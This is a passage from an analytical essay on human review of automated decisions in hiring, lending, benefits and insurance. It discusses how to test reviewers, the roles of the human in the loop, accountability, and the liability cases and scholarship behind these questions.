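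Most agencies could not fill in the first two rows of such a table, because they do not know which results were wrong. In Poland there was often no correct answer to compare with. The ministry had adjusted the scoring to put roughly 60%, and later 70%, of people in the middle group, based on its budget rather than an estimate of anyone's chances, so a clerk who moved someone to another group was neither right nor wrong in the sense the example assumes.

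### Testing the reviewer

The most direct test is to plant errors in the reviewer's ordinary work and count how many she catches, as suggested above for hiring tools under the EU AI Act. The organisation must also count how often she changes outputs it knows to be correct, or A and B would get the same result. In *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, Bedard et al. (2026) registered a trial in which human resources and finance professionals check documents with planted errors. The researchers describe the assistant to them as an AI tool, a human employee or an "AI employee". In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers varied whether the AI's first few suggestions were all right or all wrong, to see whether early impressions affect later checking.

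An employer needs a fair number of test files to measure how often a reviewer catches errors. If she catches 20 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could be between about 27% and 54%. Telling A from B takes even more files. Among 100 correct outputs, A would wrongly change about two and B probably none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 1,000, A would wrongly change about 20 and B about two.

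Planted errors must never take effect, so somebody has to remove a fake refusal before the letter goes out. The test also changes the reviewer's behaviour, because people look harder when they expect traps. This is partly an advantage. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University, who says that if nothing is ever wrong, "your brain will tune out", and suggests that banks need ways to keep reviewers engaged. But if one test file in five contains an error and one ordinary file in 20 does, the reviewer will probably do better in the test than on a normal day. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of error that somebody thought of planting.

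The Austrian employment service could have run a different test by hiding the computer's rating until the adviser had entered her own. Suppose a reviewer records her judgment this way for 200 files and at first disagrees with the software on 30. If she then gives way on 28 of them, her final decisions agree with the software in 99% of cases, but her employer can see that she changed her initial judgment in those 28. To find out whether she was right to change it, the employer can have a colleague examine those files without the software's output. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, a practical guide by behavioralengineer, recommends this order for everyday work too, but concedes that the software's answer still influences reviewers. Using it routinely takes almost as much work as deciding without software, but a few dozen files a month may be enough for a test.

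Neither test shows what happened to the people concerned. That requires an audit of outcomes, in which the organisation takes the cases where reviewers departed from the tool and later checks who was right, for example whether applicants who got a loan against the software's advice repaid it. These audits usually examine the tool and leave out the reviewers. Euronews (2024) reports that the Spanish firm Dribia examined data on Catalan prisoners from 2015 to 2020 and found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality in RisCanvi. Dribia also found that the tool had failed to identify prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend. The validators had presumably approved most of these ratings too, and an audit that included them could have shown whether they noticed anything.

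Outcomes are known for only some decisions. Nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, or whether a prisoner who was not released would have reoffended. An agency can partly solve this problem by assigning files at random to several reviewers. If a lenient loan officer approves 70 of every 100 applicants and a strict one approves 60, the extra ten are roughly the applicants whom only the strict officer would refuse. If nine of them repay, she has been refusing good customers.

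Levitina argues that without continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, oversight could even make things worse for the people affected. Outcome audits are too slow to be the only form of assessment. The reoffending data for RisCanvi took years to collect, and Andrés Pueyo objected to another audit, by the organisation Eticas, because it used data from 2015 and the algorithm had changed substantially since. An employer whose hiring software changes every few months would have to rely mainly on planted errors and recorded first judgments, and repeat these checks after each update.

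## Whether to define the human by words, roles or procedures

An employer can plant errors in the work a reviewer checks to measure how many she catches. This is the right test only if her job is to catch mistakes, and few laws on human involvement specify the job. A legislature might also want her to explain a refusal, listen to the applicant or answer for the result. Some scholars would settle the question of her job with better definitions, some would have lawmakers specify her role or post, and others would rely on the procedure around her.

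### Shared definitions

In their Verfassungsblog article, Schwemer and Koivisto argue that lawyers could write common EU definitions of oversight, intervention and review without first deciding whether, when and how people should take part in automated decisions.

Common definitions would help a company that has to follow several laws at once. The supermarket chain that ranks job applicants could learn from a single text that "oversight" concerns the system and "intervention" concerns a particular case. It would then be less likely to assume that having a well-trained overseer also satisfies the GDPR.

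Definitions of the three terms would have helped less in the disputes that reached the courts. Uber and its drivers could have agreed on a definition of intervention and still disagreed about what two employees in Kraków had done. The SCHUFA case depended on the meaning of the word "decision", which is not one of the three terms. California's rule on medical refusals was already explicit, but this did not prevent the dispute over Cigna's doctors.

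Drafters also cannot put off for long deciding how thorough a review must be and who may do it. If they define review as "a fresh assessment by a qualified person", a glance is not enough and organisations must pay for qualified staff. If they leave out "fresh" and "qualified", they allow a glance by someone unqualified. Colorado's legislature made such a choice when it forbade reviewers to default to the software's output.

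If legislators avoid the choice, others will make it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) objects that the AI Act treats oversight as effective without offering evidence and leaves standards bodies to define it. Schwemer and Koivisto themselves doubt that clearer terms are enough. They suspect the problem may be that it is hard to regulate machines without using people as intermediaries.

### What would happen without her

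Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch is easier to apply than "in the loop", because a lawyer can often see from a flow chart whether a decision would take effect if the person did nothing. But the answer depends on which process the lawyer examines, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. The loan officer is a gate for the loan but has no part in the SCHUFA score. The test is therefore useful only after somebody has decided which process matters.

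Their scheme also covers the Finnish officials who work on a system before it decides any cases. Under it, people can exercise control in advance by setting limits on what the software may do, as long as they can inspect the results and revise those limits while the system is in use. A choice that nobody can revisit counts as design and not as control. Kela's staff would probably pass this test because they check samples of decisions and can change the rules, but a contractor who delivered the code and left would not.

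A Cigna doctor who signs refusals in batches is as much a gate as one who studies every record. Baum and Laux accept this because they set out to describe positions, not to judge how well people fill them. A law that defined the human only by causal position would treat the two doctors alike.

Baum and Laux offer a second test that separates them better, which is whether the person could have reached her judgment without the software. An Austrian adviser who had interviewed a client before seeing the rating could have done so, but the parcel company's manager, who saw only a score and "below target on 14 of 20 shifts", could not. An overseer needs some of this independence, and she can lose it over time. Baum and Laux give the example of an intensive care doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that she has adopted its way of assessing danger, even when she overrules it. An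 employer that checked her competence only when it appointed her would miss the change.

### Nine reasons to have a person there

The American legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price complain in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that policymakers rarely explain what they want the human to do, which makes it impossible to tell whether she is doing it. They list nine possible roles. The examples in the table apply these roles to the cases discussed so far.

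| Role | What the person is there to do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Correct errors, unsuitable results and bias | Loan officer who notices a wrong birth date |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Overseer with a stop button under the AI Act |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Finnish official who reconsiders a refusal |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Austrian adviser who discusses the rating with her client |
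| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Official who approves a Finnish benefit system |
| Stand-in | Prove that something was done, or represent human values | Doctor who signs refusals in batches |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Manager who must corroborate a dismissal in California |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | No law discussed so far has this stated aim |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Care coordinator who deals with a patient's family |

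The list of roles explains why people can disagree about the same reviewer. An interview with an Uber driver may be worthwhile because it lets the driver speak, even if it seldom changes the outcome. An employer who counted only corrected errors would abolish the interview. Testing reviewers with planted errors measures how well they perform the corrective role and almost nothing else.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows how much depends on the purpose of human review. Its software, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them did not check. If they did not reply, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, but the reviewers seem to have prevented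 many false accusations. They still failed if their role was to make the accusations reliable. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. This would be adequate if the aim were to have somebody answerable, but it does little for accuracy unless the state also improves the reviews.

Crootof and colleagues warn against the usual reasoning for putting a person in the loop. In 1951 Paul Fitts, who studied air traffic control, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Lawmakers who think this way expect to combine a reviewer's judgment with a computer's consistency, but the result can just as easily combine human slowness with the rigidity of software. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the person and the software as one system.

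A list of roles leaves open who will fill them and under what conditions. One person can hold several roles, and some roles conflict with each other. A care coordinator who has to reassure a family on the insurer's behalf is badly placed to tell them that the predicted discharge date is wrong. A statute could name the required role, but somebody would still have to check whether the person in the post can perform it.

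### The employer's use of the rule

In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, the legal scholar Goldenfein distinguishes three forms of oversight by how organisations arrange the work, and objects to treating oversight as one general thing. The law may require a human to serve as a final decision-maker, a system operator or a supply chain input. Each form creates a different relationship between the human and the organisation that controls the software, with different consequences for who is accountable.

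Cigna's medical directors fit the first form, because refusals were formally their decisions. The overseer in the AI Act looks like a system operator. The third form is harder to match with a case, but it may fit the staff of naviHealth, whose work other insurers, such as Security Health Plan, bought along with the company's prediction tool.

Goldenfein argues that rules on oversight serve as a management tool, which companies can use to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. naviHealth's division of labour fits this description, since it reserved its relatively few doctors for cases that might end in a refusal. California's privacy regulations encourage a similar calculation by exempting companies whose reviewers qualify.

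This explains why an organisation might choose the cheapest human who has the desired legal effect. It does not prove that the rule is useless, since fire doors installed only to satisfy an insurer still hold back a fire. Goldenfein's premise that studies consistently find no improvement in performance from oversight is also too strong. The screeners in Allegheny County, for example, corrected many of their algorithm's errors. His more useful point is that one should ask what the organisation gains from the reviewer before trusting its description of her work.

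### A safeguard that is easy to verify

Procedure appeals to lawyers because they can check whether people followed it. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, notes that human oversight fits easily into existing legal processes and that digital records can prove somebody pressed a button. She warns that oversight may for the same reason become an "empty procedural shell". The parcel company's log would accurately record 60 approvals by an authorised manager, even though the review was almost worthless.

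Koulu looks to older legal procedure for the value of a human decision-maker. A judge has discretion to take account of unusual circumstances, and the parties experience being heard. Written reasons let others check both. The reasons must address the arguments in the particular case, since a general phrase would fit any case.

A duty to give specific reasons is harder to satisfy without considering the case than a duty to click. Cigna's reason for rejecting Nick van Terheyden's appeal was poor, but because a doctor had written it down, others could see what was wrong with it. Uber's reviewers left no such explanation. Written reasons are becoming weaker evidence of human review, however, because a language model can write a different, plausible explanation for each of 60 dismissals within seconds. A court would want to know whether the manager wrote her reasons before or after she saw the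 software's.

Lazcoz and de Hert want the organisation to keep examining its reviewers. They trace European rules on automated decisions to two worries in the Commission's drafts of the early 1990s. One was that people would lose influence over decisions based on their "data shadow", and the other was that an official or manager would trust seemingly objective software too much and give up responsibility. Human intervention on request addresses the first worry by helping the applicant contest a decision. Lazcoz and de Hert think lawyers have neglected the second.

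They also disagree with scholars who would judge each human intervention separately. One decision can't show whether a reviewer suffers from automation bias, because she may have approved a refusal after careful thought. An organisation can judge this better by looking at 1,000 of her decisions, the time she had for them and the consequences she would face for disagreeing. This is a good argument for assessing the whole arrangement, but a court must still decide the case of the applicant in front of it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal could not have treated all four drivers alike, since Uber had interviewed only one of them.

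The usual tool for such an assessment is the data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires one for extensive automated profiling that leads to significant decisions, whether or not a person takes part. This gives it an advantage over Article 22, because a bank cannot avoid it by adding a clerk. If the assessment finds that the clerk contributes nothing, Lazcoz and de Hert expect the bank to redesign her work. If that fails, the bank must treat the refusals as solely automated, and so needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

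In effect, this puts the organisation in the loop, because management has to react to what it learns about the reviewer. But management also writes the assessment, which Lazcoz and de Hert concede is mainly self-assessment. The GDPR does not always require the organisation to consult the people affected. An organisation may also neglect the task, as the Dutch tax authority did for most of its selection tools. An applicant who never sees the assessment cannot challenge a flattering account of the clerk's work. Publishing a summary with the number of cases per reviewer and the override rate would give outsiders something to question.

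### A human without an office

Koivisto questions a basic assumption behind all these proposals, that the legal meaning of "a human" is clear. Older laws gave power to people with a particular office or profession, such as judges, civil servants or doctors. Laws on technology often give it to "a human" or "a natural person", who qualifies mainly by not being a machine. In her view, legislators took this concept from engineers and ethics guidelines without working out how it fits into public law.

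The word "human" also covers people with unequal power. A benefits official exercises the state's power over a claimant and may refuse her unfairly without any software, yet the two appear to be on the same side if the law contrasts humans with machines. People affected by an official's decision need protection from the official too, which is why administrative law requires officials to investigate, hear people and give reasons.

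Defining the human by role answers part of this objection. The Finnish official who reconsiders an automated decision already has a civil servant's duties, so the law doesn't have to create a new role. The EU AI Act requires competence, training, authority and support, but gives the recruiter who oversees a hiring tool no professional body to back her if she disagrees with her employer. The medical directors were fully qualified professionals, but their case shows that an employer can keep the title and take away the work that gave it meaning.

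Besides the missing qualifications, Koivisto objects that a human official does not automatically counterbalance mechanical decisions, because bureaucracies have long trained officials to apply rules in fixed steps and without personal feeling. If Kela told its caseworkers to stop every housing allowance when the form is missing, a tenant in hospital would gain nothing from having a caseworker. The official's job must include some discretion, and the legislature must know why it wants a person to exercise it. A job description can specify the discretion, but the reason has to come from something like the list of roles.

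### The employee who takes the blame

The accountability role is the easiest to fill badly. Koulu uses the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an employee with little control over a system may absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company that chose it.

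Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain with another ship, which killed ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone new navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. The helmsmen could then transfer steering control to each other by accident, and the notice showing who had it was in very small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences, and the Navy later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version.

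A thorough enough investigation can shift blame back to the organisation. Boeing initially blamed the pilots after two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight control system and learned that Boeing had misled the regulator, which left the training materials inadequate.

Claimants in this field have mostly pursued the organisation rather than the individual reviewer. The drivers sued Uber, the patients sued the insurers, and the GDPR puts the duties on the controller. But an employer can still discipline a reviewer after losing a case, and fear of trouble can affect her decisions, as it did in the Polish job centres. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, whose work Crootof and colleagues discuss, expect a similar effect in medicine. If following a very accurate diagnostic system becomes the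 accepted standard of care, a doctor who departs from it and is wrong risks liability, so she has good reason to agree with the software every time, even though she remains in the loop.

Making reviewers liable for approving errors would create the opposite incentive. A clerk who could lose her job over one wrong refusal would approve doubtful loans or pass every file to her manager. It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they could have prevented with the time, information and power they had. The Finnish official who approves a benefit system can reasonably be held responsible for not reading the test results. A doctor whose employer allowed her only a few seconds per claim should share responsibility with whoever set that workload, though she could have refused to sign.

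### Three set-ups and who answers for them

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, try to make the division of responsibility more precise by using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. This is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. They treat the human as that source. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The power to stop the program without any result does not meet this test.

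This gives three main set-ups:

- In *trivial monitoring* the program asks no real question, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- In *endpoint action* it asks one real question at the end, and the person's answer is the result.
- In *involved interaction* it asks several, possibly without any fixed limit, and continues its work with the answers.

A clerk who can only release or hold back an automated loan refusal is a trivial monitor. A loan officer who sees the score and chooses whether to lend performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the software might prompt the officer to check whether the date of birth matches the photograph, recalculate, and then prompt her to check whether the applicant's new job is permanent.

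Chiodo and colleagues read Article 22 as generally prohibiting trivial monitoring for significant decisions but currently allowing endpoint action. They want the law to push organisations towards involved interaction, because each question reveals something about what the software is doing. They think involved interaction might have kept lenders from deferring to SCHUFA's score. The woman with the mistyped birth date would have benefited from the question about her photograph.

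The number of questions is a poor measure of quality, however, as the paper partly concedes. A reviewer can click through 20 questions as thoughtlessly as through one. The formal account also leaves out human limits. In principle, 20 yes-or-no questions may be equivalent to one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) options, but no person could use the list. A loan officer who could always answer differently but never does also has the same formal status as one who weighs each file.

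The authors identify a trade-off for liability. With an endpoint action, it is easy to see what the person contributed, but the software's reasoning before that point may be opaque. With an involved interaction, the record of questions and answers makes the process easier to explain, but it is harder to say which answer or calculation caused the harm. They call this trade-off unavoidable. That seems right for blaming individuals, but less so for compensating victims, because a law can make the organisation liable even if no one can identify the step that caused the harm.

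Some writers look to English asbestos cases for a way to divide liability. Workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after exposure at several employers could not prove whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for, so a firm where a man had spent four of his ten years working with asbestos might owe 40%. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how much a bank, a credit agency and a loan officer each contributed to a wrongful refusal. Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma later that year, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one responsible employer. This rule would suit a rejected applicant better, since she would not have to work out the shares herself.

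The paper's example of a scapegoat is less clear-cut than the naval one. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified her several times, and warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact. That is roughly a human reaction time, so the warning was useless. The employee was held criminally liable and the company was not, although investigators criticised Uber's safety culture. But the employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, for about six seconds, and might have seen the pedestrian by watching the road. The employee deserved some blame, but so did the people who relied on one person's unbroken attention as a safeguard.

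### The case against examining the post

Many of these arguments support the organisational reading. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that human overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. An employer can change their competence and incentives, and a court that looks only at wording or at the sequence of steps will miss both. The objections to this reading are mostly practical but serious.

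A definition based on procedures is expensive to check. A customer refused a €10 phone contract cannot pay lawyers to read as many internal documents as the Cigna case involved. She needs a test that she or a junior official can apply in an afternoon. Shifting the burden of proof to the company, as in the Uber case, helps, but somebody must still read what the company submits. Regulators could do this once for thousands of customers, but Colorado's budget of four-tenths of a post suggests that some will not have the staff.

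The reading also encourages paperwork. Lazcoz and de Hert acknowledge that accountability requires much restructuring and documentation. A company asked about its reviewers' competence and authority will produce certificates and an organisational chart. Records generated by the work, such as when a reviewer opened a case and which results they changed, are harder to embellish. But they also let the employer monitor its reviewers, and a log kept to prove that reviewers take enough time could also be used to identify the slow ones. A law that requires such records should also restrict their use in performance targets.

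A small organisation may have no separate post to examine. In a shop with eight employees, the owner may choose the software, read its output, dismiss the worker and hear the complaint. Baum and Laux concede that a second, independent overseer is sometimes not feasible. A small shop could perhaps use an outside reviewer, as American patients can use an independent doctor. Small businesses also make few decisions, so an owner who dismisses two people a year can spend a day on each. Asking her for evidence of that day would be more sensible than asking for a training programme and an oversight policy. Her main weakness is that she may not understand the software's score, and its supplier is better placed to remedy this.

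Employers can also fairly complain about uncertainty. If lawfulness depends on workload and incentives, the same refusal might be valid in a quiet week but invalid in a busy one. Baum and Laux note that there is no agreed standard for when oversight makes a system safe enough. Judges are also not experts in staffing. An English court suggested a reasonable approach in a 2019 case about police facial recognition, which Lazcoz and de Hert cite. The court must decide whether the controller has met its legal duty, but it will not necessarily substitute its own judgment for the controller's on every point. Under this approach, a bank could choose between longer reviews and fewer files, and the court would ask whether its choice gave the clerk a real chance to disagree. Regulators could further reduce the uncertainty by publishing the workloads they would normally accept for common tasks.

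Strict demands on reviewers may also persuade organisations to do without them. Crootof and colleagues describe organisations reacting this way to other rules. YouTube reportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because involving a person would raise the expectation of a costly fair-use analysis. The US National Security Agency reportedly reasoned that no "search" had taken place under the Constitution if no human looked at the collected material. An employer could likewise leave dismissals to software if reviewing them properly cost far more. The general prohibition in Article 22 limits this incentive in the EU, but Britain has replaced it with safeguards for most decisions.
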